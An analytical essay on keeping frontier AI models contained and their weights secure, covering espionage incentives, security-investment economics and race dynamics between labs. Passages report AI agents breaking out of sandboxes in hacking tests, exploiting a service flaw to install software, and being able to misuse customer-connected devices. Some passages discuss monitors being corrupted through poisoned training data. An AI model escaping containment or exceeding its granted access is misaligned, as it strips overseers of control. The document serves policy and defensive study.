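Besides asking forbidden questions, someone in the contractors' position could connect the model to their own software and tell it to act. This would give it a way out of the box that the lab had never approved. A lab therefore has to control who can use a boxed model almost as carefully as it guards the file. Controlling use is harder because far more people need to use the model. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback, and outside companies had vetted them.

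### Why labs keep giving agents more access

Many customers want models that can do a whole job. A model that can log in and correct a company's accounts is worth more than one that only explains how, but it needs permission to change them. Each such permission is a deliberate opening in the box. None of these permissions requires the weights to leave the lab, so a lab can guard its weights more closely every year while its agents gain access to more outside systems.

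In April 2026, Anthropic began a security drive in which it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. By the end of August, it was also offering research labs and manufacturers a preview of a shared standard for AI agents that operate physical devices. These decisions are consistent with each other, and a shared standard may well be safer than having each factory devise its own. But the restrictions on Anthropic's clusters don't stop an agent from misusing a machine that a customer has connected to it.

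Anthropic treats the risks as separate. It says that it now has to deal with its own models hacking out of its systems, and with people turning models against it, in addition to the usual risk of theft. It also admits that its months of security work overlooked evaluations, where the July incidents were found, and especially evaluations run by other companies.

Even rare failures will happen often if agents do enough work. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company whose agents did ten million tasks a day would have more than 400 break-ins daily. Ordinary work should be much safer, because Anthropic's figure comes from hacking tests without the usual safeguards. But even at a thousandth of that rate, the company would have a break-in every two or three days.

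Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, is more pessimistic. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he argues that attempts to control AI are futile and that governments should concentrate on defending against it. He compares AI agents to genies that grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. People can't spell out everything they mean, he says, so a clever enough agent will always be able to find an unwanted way to do what they asked.

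The incidents support his point about genies, because in each one the agents were pursuing a task someone had given them. His conclusion about control goes further than the evidence. It rests largely on the spread of open-weight models, which no single lab can recall. That is a serious problem for any plan to restrict AI everywhere, but it doesn't show that a lab would fail to keep one model in an air-gapped building. His advice about defence is useful either way, because the software maintainer who rejected the malicious code protected people after every other barrier had failed.

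Labs narrow their agents' access after an accident. OpenAI accepted slower research in return for stricter controls, and Anthropic briefly stopped its hacking tests. But those were tests. A lab can run most tests offline, but it can't do that with an agent that paying customers use to answer their email or manage their servers. For those products, the lab has to rely on narrow permissions, monitors that can block an action in time and the agent's good behaviour.

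Thiergart and colleagues expect the best models to come to earn more from research inside the lab, which would make an air gap easier to accept. But OpenAI's agents were also working inside the lab, and they used a flaw in a service that let them install software for their tasks. An air-gapped lab would need another way to bring in that software. Its agents' discoveries would also have to leave the lab before anyone could make a drug or a chip from them, and people would have to check that the designs were safe to use.

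## Espionage as a motive for a single lab

Every defence described so far means a lab loses money, time or customers. Premise 4 is that fear of spies gives labs a reason to adopt these defences anyway. Competition between labs complicates this a good deal, so it is easier to start with a single lab that only has to decide how much its own model is worth protecting.

### The selfish case for a strong lock

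A leading lab spends billions of dollars on chips, staff and failed experiments to produce a model, which is stored as a file. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner points out that an adversary could match all that work by stealing the file. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Chinese companies could then distill the stolen model's abilities into smaller models, which would get them around US limits on chip exports. They could sell those models for much less than the owner charges.

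An owner would want to prevent this even if it dismissed worries about escaping AI as nonsense, because it wants to keep what it paid for. Premise 4 is attractive because nobody has to convince the company's executives that AI is dangerous.

Some businesses guard their secrets well out of self-interest alone. Aschenbrenner gives the example of quantitative trading firms. Several people told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would be enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets.

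But a trading firm feels such a loss almost at once, because a rival using the same strategy takes the same profits. If a foreign intelligence agency gets a lab's weights, the lab still has its own copy and its customers, and may lose no sales that year. The billions it spent on training are also a poor guide to what it would lose, since that money is gone whether or not anyone steals the model.

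The lab can still lose the extra income it earns by being ahead. The Cipher Brief cites experts who put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind American AI in 2025. If a thief would have caught up in nine months anyway, the owner loses about nine months of advantage. The owner could lose far more if the thief used the model to speed up its own research, which is the case Aschenbrenner fears most.

### Former spies and walled-off offices

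Labs have reacted to the threat of espionage. In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI before he joined in August 2025. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and walled off parts of its offices as "tented spaces". Meta keeps its most advanced AI lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

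Hiring has also grown quickly. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

This hiring is cheap for companies of this size. If Anthropic's 56 hires each earned $500,000, they would cost $28 million a year, while the strongest attackers RAND considers can spend $1 billion on one operation. The hiring shows that labs take spies seriously, but not that they would pay for measures as expensive as SL5.

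OpenAI had already tightened its security in 2025. That July, the Financial Times reported that the company had sped up an overhaul after DeepSeek released a competing model in January. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. The company put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, kept some of its technology on offline computers, and blocked internet connections that nobody had specifically approved. It also limited which employees could discuss sensitive projects.

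Few of these measures would stop distillation, but OpenAI's reaction is mildly encouraging for premise 4. Fear of distillation led OpenAI to strengthen its defences against another kind of copying, and some of those defences would also make it harder for an AI to get out.

Anthropic told investors about the threat in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public. Constantin quotes the company as saying that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. The company also warned that foreign states and competitors might put pressure on people after they join. Companies list almost every possible risk in these filings, and risks fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in this one, so a warning alone is weak evidence of fear. The fake applicants are better evidence because they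 have already turned up.

In 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging he copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer over a listening device in a company conference room. Ma reports that the Justice Department accused the engineer of communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family.

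None of these cases is known to involve the weights of a leading model. They involve employees and know-how, which helps explain why labs have hired so many people to vet and watch their staff. Those people may catch a spy, but they do very little to contain an AI. A lab can therefore respond sensibly to espionage even if much of what it spends on that response doesn't strengthen the box.

### Anthropic's security drive

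Anthropic made a more disruptive change in April 2026, when its security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. This effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers paused training new models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Every team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

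Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters by default, reduced standing access to the weights, and made its internal services check each other's identity before communicating. Its engineers retired old shared services, tightened the sandboxes that isolate running programs, and improved real-time monitoring for unexpected behaviour on the company's machines. Anthropic also uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes.

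This is the best evidence that a lab will give up some progress for security. It is also the most useful for boxing, because the block on outgoing traffic applies to both a spy's program and an AI's.

But Anthropic had other motives besides fear of espionage. It said its exposure was growing faster than its defences because Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company was using so many AI agents internally that its usual access controls no longer suited them, and it was adding infrastructure very quickly. In August, it named its own models as a danger alongside theft. Outsiders can't tell how much of the drive Anthropic would have carried out if it had worried only about theft.

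Embarrassment over the Claude Code leak may also have been a motive, though Anthropic doesn't mention the leak as a reason. The drive began within days of reports about the leak, which exposed 500,000 lines of source code according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

The direct cost was modest. Even if each of the 150 engineers cost $1 million a year, three months of their time would come to less than $40 million, although the delayed features may have cost more. The drive also lasted only one spring, whereas SL5 would slow Anthropic down for as long as it was in force. That would be a much bigger sacrifice for a company that told investors in October that its success depends in large part on developing the best models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

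### How much a selfish company should spend

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out how much a company should spend to protect a piece of information if it cares only about its own losses. Their calculation uses three things:

- **Vulnerability (v)** is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company adds nothing to its present security.
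- **Loss (L)** is what a successful attack would cost the company, adjusted for the chance that anyone attacks at all. The examples below assume that someone will.
- **The breach function, S(z, v),** gives the chance of a successful attack that remains after the company spends an amount z on extra security.

Without extra security, the company's expected loss is v × L. If it spends z, its total expected cost is z + S(z, v) × L. It should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

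Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of breach functions. In both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss.

To see where the number comes from, suppose every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that S = v × e^(−kz), where a larger k means more effective security. The company's total cost is lowest at z = ln(kvL)/k, if kvL is greater than 1. As a fraction of the expected loss, this spending is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL, and it reaches its maximum of 1/e when x = e. The company should spend less than this maximum if security is more effective, because it can get enough for less money, or if security is less effective, because the benefits of spending more are too small. If x is 1 or less, it should spend nothing extra.

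If a lab has a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen and would lose $10 billion from the theft, its expected loss is $2 billion, and it should spend at most about $0.74 billion on security. If the theft would instead do $100 billion of harm to everyone, including the lab, the expected loss is $20 billion, which could justify spending up to about $7.4 billion.

Those are upper limits, and the best amount may be lower. The table compares cheap and expensive security using the same simple breach function.

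| Cost of halving the chance of theft | Best extra spending, counting only the lab's loss | Best extra spending, counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0.51 billion | $0.74 billion, leaving a 7.4% chance | $2.4 billion, leaving a 0.7% chance |
| $5.1 billion | Nothing, leaving a 20% chance | $7.4 billion, leaving a 7.4% chance |

The selfish lab buys a fair amount of security when it is cheap, though less than it should. It buys none when security is expensive, even though $7.4 billion would be well spent from everyone else's point of view. Premise 4 is therefore more believable for SL3 than for SL5, which is much more expensive.

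### When the limit does not hold

Gordon and Loeb assume that the company makes one decision for one period, cares only about its average loss, and knows how well each measure works. They also assume that attackers don't adapt to those measures, that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that no finite amount of spending removes the risk completely.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 percent limit holds for every breach function that fits their assumptions. Jan Willemson showed that it doesn't in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), by constructing a function for which the best level of spending can reach 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed the assumptions slightly, he found functions for which it comes arbitrarily close to 100 percent. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved, in *IT Security Investment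 and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012), that the limit holds if no extra dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

Strong security for weights may well break Baryshnikov's condition. A partial air gap gives very little protection, because a spy needs only one connection, so the last part of the work can remove more risk than all the earlier work. Suppose a $1.5 billion project would remove the whole risk and anything cheaper would be useless. The lab in the example has an expected loss of $2 billion, so it should pay for the project, even at 75 percent of the expected loss.

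Even so, a company that cares only about its average loss should never spend more than the whole expected loss, because doing nothing would cost less. The counterexamples can therefore raise the lab's limit from $0.74 billion to at most $2 billion, still far below the $7.4 billion that could be worth spending when everyone's losses count. A company might spend more than $2 billion if a theft could bankrupt it, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

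### Losses that fall on other people

The $100 billion in the example is an illustration, but most of the harm from a theft would probably fall outside the lab. The Cipher Brief predicts that China will use stolen models in its armed forces and in attacks on US infrastructure. The victims would be governments, power companies and their customers. They might have trouble making the lab pay, since someone else would have carried out the attack.

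A company also can't lose more than it has. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, to cover. The company has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an incident did $1 trillion of damage, Anthropic could pay for only a small part of it, so a selfish owner would have no financial reason to guard against the rest.

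If nobody will insure a lab against the worst cases, the lab has one less source of pressure to improve its security. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would inspect the lab and charge it more for weak security, much as fire insurers charge companies less if they install sprinklers.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty may lead its directors to spend more on security than Gordon and Loeb would recommend. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, so a hospital that lost its records to a stolen model could not sue Anthropic for breaching it.

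Anthropic could afford to spend more, but it would find the loss of speed harder to accept. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and $7.4 billion is less than 1 percent of that.

### Ladish on the incentive problem

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs the research group Palisade Research, made a similar argument before these events in a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). He accepts that companies have a real reason to protect valuable property. When he was at Anthropic, its security team was two people working part-time. By February 2024 it had a few dozen members and planned to double.

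He thought such incentives might be enough for SL3, and perhaps for SL4 at some companies, but very probably not for SL5. Labs might need five years of research to reach SL5. He guessed that this would cost about a third of a company's total budget, and any company that paid it would fall behind those that didn't.

A third of a company's $30 billion annual spending is $10 billion. Under the 37 percent limit, spending that much makes sense only if the company's expected loss is at least $27 billion a year. A 20 percent chance each year of losing $136 billion would meet that threshold. A loss of that size isn't absurd, since it is about a sixth of what investors thought OpenAI was worth in March 2026, but a board would have to be very worried about espionage to accept the estimate.

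Ladish said his estimate was rough, and it may now be too high, because labs spend far more on chips than they did in 2024, while the cost of vetting staff or guarding a building does not rise as fast. His forecast of how secure incentives would make the labs has held up better. Nearly three years later, the published ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3.

He also gave an example in which a strong motive to protect secrets wasn't enough. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter aircraft, but Chinese spies stole many of the plans. They broke into some of the less secure companies involved in the project and used that access to reach others. A lab that rents data centres and sends work to contractors has the same weakness, however much it wants to protect its weights.

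### Thefts that nobody hears about

Fear of theft also depends on hearing about thefts. Ladish agrees with RAND's experts that most state attacks stay hidden. He cites leaked US National Security Agency records, in which most targets had never appeared in public reports of attacks. In 2024, he expected that states had already stolen model weights.

If managers judge the danger by the cases they know about, they will spend too little. If only one theft in five comes to light, they might treat a 20 percent risk as a 4 percent risk. In the earlier example, that would lower Gordon and Loeb's limit on spending from $0.74 billion to about $0.15 billion. Intelligence agencies could partly correct this underestimate by telling labs what they know, as The Cipher Brief recommends.

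A hidden theft may also do the lab less financial harm. A state that uses stolen weights to plan cyberattacks isn't competing for the lab's customers, and if nobody learns of the theft, investors and customers have no reason to leave. So the threat of espionage gives labs the least motive to prevent secret military use of their models, which is the use other people have most reason to fear.

Companies don't always disclose the breaches they find. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI. The hacker hadn't taken customer data, and executives didn't think a foreign state was involved. They may have been right about that, but their decision kept other labs from learning about the breach and spared OpenAI some of the embarrassment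 that might have pushed it to spend more on security.

### What happens as models become more valuable

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that the motive will get stronger. A lab has more to lose from the theft of a better model, so it should spend more to protect that model. In *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the newsletter Platformer made the related point that Mythos gave thieves a much better reason to steal Anthropic's weights. Anthropic began its security drive that same month, partly for this reason.

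Gordon and Loeb's calculation partly supports the reply. Suppose a later model is ten times as valuable and ten times as dangerous, so that its theft would cost the lab $100 billion and everyone together $1 trillion. If $0.51 billion still halves the chance of theft, a selfish lab's best spending rises from $0.74 billion to $2.4 billion, and the chance of theft falls from 7.4 percent to 0.7 percent. In this case the lab's self-interest is enough to keep the expected harm to everyone at about $7.4 billion, even though a single theft would do ten times as much damage.

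But a more valuable model also attracts more capable thieves, which Gordon and Loeb's calculation leaves out. If stronger attackers raise the cost of halving the risk to $5.1 billion, the lab should spend $7.4 billion, ten times as much as before, and would still have the same 7.4 percent chance of losing its weights. The expected harm to everyone would rise to about $74 billion.

The reply also assumes that a model's danger to others grows no faster than its value to its owner. That may be true of a model that is mainly good at office work, but it is less likely for one unusually good at finding flaws in other people's software. The owner may earn little from that ability, while a thief could use it against almost anyone.

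### Making labs pay for other people's safety

When a company's decisions put others at risk, governments usually try to make the company take those risks into account. They can set rules, make it liable for the damage, or pay for part of the protection.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also ran intelligence work at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times in December 2026 that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as Mehta reports. She also saw a mismatch between the risks the labs describe and what they spend on security, according to Faisal. Gordon and Loeb's work gives one explanation. Executives may sincerely believe that a theft would be a disaster for the world and still approve a security budget that makes sense only for the company.

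Government funding for part of the security work could help where rules alone would meet resistance. In the table's more expensive case, the lab wouldn't spend any of its own money, but it might accept SL5 equipment and guards if a government paid for them. This is close to Brundage's proposal that governments and companies share the cost. The funding wouldn't make up for lost speed, and taxpayers would be helping some very rich companies guard their own property.

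OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to require developers of leading models to secure the systems they control, and to extend the same duty to companies that host or sell those models and to the people who use them. A requirement this general doesn't specify which attackers a lab has to stop, so a lab at SL2 could claim to have secured its systems. A rule that required SL4 or SL5 and gave inspectors access to check would address losses that a company wouldn't budget for out of fear of espionage alone, and it would also apply to the company's rivals.

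## How racing changes the incentive

Gordon and Loeb's calculation gives the amount a lab should spend on security if it only has its own losses to consider. A lab in a race also has to worry that a rival will overtake it while its researchers wait for permission to run an experiment. Premise 4 therefore depends on how much strict security slows research and how far ahead the lab starts.

### What strict security does to research

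Under light security, a researcher studying why a lab's best model sometimes lies about its work might load the model, record what happens inside it and start an experiment the same afternoon. Under SL5 conditions, she would need approval for the experiment and for any new software it used. She might not be able to take her recordings off the network, because they could reveal something about the weights. She could discuss the results with fewer colleagues, and she would hear less about other teams' work that might have helped her.

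AI researchers rely on many small programs written by outsiders, some by one person working in their spare time. To reach SL5, a lab might have to rewrite many of these programs, which would take its engineers a long time. The rewritten programs may also be less secure at first, because people find flaws by using software and few people will have used the new versions.

A lab would also have to restrict its newest AI models, which may be its fastest researchers but which it has had the least time to test. These restrictions would slow the lab more as AI does more of its research.

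Strict security could hinder safety research more than other work, since much of that research consists of testing the most capable model available and trying to get past the controls around it. Researchers could then take longer to learn how strong a box needs to be.

Brundage adds that annoyed researchers might leave for a nearby competitor or leave the country. He thinks a company could not tolerate a measure that slowed its research or product development by 50 percent. Most individual measures cause a much smaller slowdown, he says, which is why companies add them bit by bit. No published measurement of the slowdown at SL4 or SL5 appears to exist, so the percentages below are only illustrations.

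### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a lab is m months ahead of a rival, and security slows its research by a fraction d. After t months, the rival has made t months of progress and the lab has made (1 − d) × t. The lead has shrunk to m − d × t, so it is gone after m/d months. A three-month lead lasts 30 months if the slowdown is 10 percent, a year if it is 25 percent and six months if it is 50 percent.

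How much a lab slows down depends on how much of its work the strict rules cover. If a fifth of the work takes twice as long and the rest is unaffected, the whole takes 20 percent longer, so the lab progresses about 17 percent more slowly. A three-month lead would then last 18 months. This is a good reason to protect only the weights and the few systems that work on them directly.

The formula assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the lab's. A rival that relies on distillation will slow down when the lab does, so the lead will last longer than m/d. But if AI does most of the research, whoever gets the better model first may pull away, so losing a few weeks could matter a great deal.

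A small lead also reduces what a thief gains and how much time the lab loses from theft. A lab that cares only about its lead should therefore accept less of a slowdown for security when the race is close. Suppose strict security cuts the yearly chance of theft by 50 percentage points. With a three-month lead, it saves the lab an average of 1.5 months a year, so it is worthwhile only if it slows the lab by less than 12.5 percent. With a nine-month lead, it saves 4.5 months, so the lab could accept a slowdown of up to 37.5 percent.

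The group most likely to steal from a lab is often not its closest competitor, either. US labs have most to fear from foreign intelligence agencies, but the company most likely to overtake a US lab is another US lab, which probably won't break into its data centre. A lab that slows down to protect its lead over China loses some of its lead over other US labs, and its customers will notice that before they notice a smaller lead over China.

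### How large the leads are

Open-weight models are the easiest to compare because their release dates are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

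Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap then grew by a day every day, and it will shrink suddenly when a better open-weight model appears, so any single figure depends on when it is measured. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives average gaps of about three months in October 2025 and four months for early 2026.

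The gap is wider for hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for two slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

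The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found that open models were four to six months behind on public sets but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private sets are probably the better guide.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also give a rough idea of how far China is behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could widen to nine months as Chinese labs contend with export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But all these comparisons use publicly available models. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and those are the models a lab would most want to box.

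The leading US companies are closer to each other. Brundage wrote in March 2025 that none was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor in the main area of competition. If a company with a two-month lead accepted a 25 percent slowdown, its nearest competitor would catch up in eight months.

### Two labs and one choice

A simple game shows how racing changes a lab's decision. Two equally good labs each choose strong or weak security. If they make the same choice, each has a business worth 10 points. If only one chooses weak security, it works faster and takes 6 points' worth of business from the other. Weak security also exposes a lab to theft. The table gives the results for expected theft losses of 4 and 8 points, with lab A's score first.

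| Lab A's security | Lab B's security | Scores if theft costs 4 | Scores if theft costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 4, 12 | 4, 8 |
| Weak | Strong | 12, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Weak | Weak | 6, 6 | 2, 2 |

If a lab with weak security loses 4 points to theft, lab A still does better with weak security whatever lab B does. It gets 12 points instead of 10 if B's security is strong, and 6 instead of 4 if B's is weak. B is in the same position, so the labs face a prisoner's dilemma in which both choose weak security and get 6 points each, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both had strong security.

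If a lab instead loses 8 points from theft, strong security leaves it 2 points better off whatever the other lab does, so both labs choose it without any agreement. In this game, a lab skimps on security if it gains more from speed than it loses from theft. The points are invented, but this rule doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

The risk of theft is most likely to outweigh the benefit of speed when the rival is also the thief, because a lab that rushes ahead with weak security gives its competitor more to steal. This would be true of two national AI projects, each full of the other's spies. For two US companies, speed is more likely to matter more, because a competitor's next release can take their customers within weeks. The US government cares about the lead over China, so it may want its labs to have strong security even when none of them would choose it alone. Premise 4 is therefore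 more plausible for governments than for companies.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that a developer has less reason to invest in security if it believes its peers are not investing. Google made much the same point when it said its security might depend on that of other companies.

Labs choose their level of security repeatedly, which might help. Each could keep its security strong as long as the other did, and threaten to relax it otherwise. In the first version of the game, a lab that cheated would gain 2 points in one round and lose 4 in every later round, so the threat would deter cheating if each lab valued the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But each lab would need to see what the other was doing, and outsiders can't settle whether Anthropic meets its own standard. The threat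 would also fail if the labs thought the next model would decide the race.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a related choice mathematically. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, in which case everyone gets nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams would hate to lose to each other.

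To see why a lead matters, suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s.

1. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected result from winning is then about s − Δ.
2. If it lets the leader win, its expected result is (1 − e) × s.
3. Winning is the better choice for the follower if s is greater than Δ/e.
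4. The leader therefore can't safely choose a level above Δ/e.

If the teams care only about winning (e = 1), a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If losing matters half as much to them, the risk falls to 60 percent. A team tied for first takes no precautions.

Safety in this model is broader than security against theft, and it includes precautions such as slow, careful boxing. In the model, a theft can reduce the leader's Δ to zero. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and a thief with a stolen AI model may count as an extra team.

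### Whether better locks feed the race

Some people draw the opposite conclusion and worry that securing the weights would make the race worse. Their argument has five steps:

1. If rivals can steal the winning model, the winner soon has to share its advantage.
2. Winning is then worth less, and losing does less harm.
3. Strong security lets the winner keep its advantage, so winning is worth more and losing is worse.
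4. Companies and states take greater risks when more depends on winning.
5. Strong security therefore makes the race more dangerous.

For example, suppose a state values the outcome at 100 points if it alone has the best model and at 20 if only its rival has it. If the loser steals the model, both end up equally well off. With an 80 percent chance of theft, the expected difference between winning and losing is 16 points. With a 10 percent chance, it is 72 points, so the state's incentive to race is four and a half times as large.

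The post *Hot Take* makes this case by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would spend much on training one except as charity. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build an AI as capable as people could dominate everyone else, so everyone would have a huge incentive to build one first.

*Hot Take* also gives good evidence against its own argument. States could probably steal models from the leading labs, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion from investors to build such an AI. If the threat of theft deterred them much, they would not have paid. They may underestimate the threat or think a company can make money from a model that a foreign state also has. Either way, removing the threat would probably add little to what companies already spend on the race.

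The first step is more believable for states, which care about military advantage. But a stolen model doesn't make two states equal if one has many times more chips. The third and fourth steps look sound. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team takes fewer safety precautions the more the teams mind losing.

Secrecy could also speed up the race by making states fear that they are behind. A state whose spies can examine a rival's best model knows roughly how far behind it is, but without that access it may assume the gap is large. Suppose two states are level, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is far ahead. Each speeds up in case that is true, sees the other speeding up, and becomes more worried. To reduce this fear, a lab could let the rival state query its best model without handing over the weights. But the rival could not easily check that this was the lab's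 best model, or that the lab wasn't hiding some of its abilities.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, however, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that knows it is only just behind can see that skipping some safety precautions could win it the race. So the effect of better secrecy probably depends on what it hides. Hiding how close the race is might calm both sides, but a state that wrongly believed it was about to lose would be better off knowing the truth.

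### What a secured lead can buy

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the US needs a healthy lead over China partly so that it has time to be careful. A lab that is well ahead can stop to test a worrying model, but it loses that time if China steals the weights.

Suppose a US lab is 12 months ahead of a Chinese one and needs six months to build its next model. The Chinese lab has fewer chips and would probably take 24 months to build the same model from the same starting point, though it might take only eight. If the Chinese lab steals the current model, a US lab that plans for the fast case can delay by only two months. If the weights stay secure, the Chinese lab first needs 12 months to catch up, so the US lab can delay by 14 months.

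Anthropic used its lead this way in 2026. Its Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, the company's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. If someone had stolen and published Mythos Preview in its first week, the defenders would have lost most of their head start.

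The example supports Aschenbrenner, though five months is a short time to repair the world's software. It also shows that a lead can run out without any known theft of weights.

A lead over China helps only if the lab feels free to use the extra time. A lab that is 14 months ahead of China but only two weeks ahead of another US company probably won't pause for a year of testing. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of the most advanced work, and his argument is much stronger for a single national project than for several competing companies.

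### Keeping rivals able to interfere

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which strong security could be a disadvantage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect a state to see a rival's attempt to build a dominating AI as a threat to its survival, whether the rival controls the AI or loses control of it. The state would respond with sabotage. It might start by secretly corrupting a training run, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and use missiles if all else failed. Each state would know this and hold back from trying to build such an AI.

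This works only if every project remains vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting large data centres from attack would be "extraordinarily prohibitive and unwise". Burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still attack it. They suggest that states agree not to build such protections, as the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also favour inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spies to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

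They do want labs to keep weights away from terrorists, which a lab at SL4 could probably do without shutting out every state. SL5 fits their plan less well. They say a single zero-day in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies, and an air-gapped network would close off much of that access. A rival that could no longer look inside or interfere quietly might trust the project less and turn to violence sooner. SL5 would not end the deterrence altogether, though, because it does nothing to protect a power station or stop a missile.

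Sabotage also endangers boxing. A lab may use one AI model to monitor another, and an agency that could corrupt a training run could probably corrupt the monitor too, for example by adding doctored examples to its training data. Even if the agency only wanted to delay the project, it could leave a dangerous model with a monitor that misses dangerous behavior. Deterrence might therefore delay the most capable systems while making the boxes around existing ones less reliable.

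### Changing the payoffs

Labs that would otherwise choose weak security may choose strong security if someone changes what they gain or lose. In the first version of the game, weak security was better by 2 points, so any change that favors strong security by more than 2 points would be enough.

One way to get labs to choose strong security is to make it slow them down less. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to support confidential computing and to fund free, well-documented designs that let staff query and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. He points out that single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services, made companies more secure and was also more convenient. If shared tools cut the gain from skimping on security from 6 points to 3, below the 4-point loss from theft, both labs would choose strong security. They would have little reason to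 keep such tools from each other, since neither would fall behind by using them.

Governments can also tell labs about thefts that never became public. In the game, a lab that faced an expected loss of 8 points but knew of only half of it would choose weak security by mistake. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, industry and cybersecurity. They suggest that governments share intelligence with labs and give them more access to government staff vetting and to government hackers who would test their defences. They expect this to help only in particular areas, and only at labs that choose to take part.

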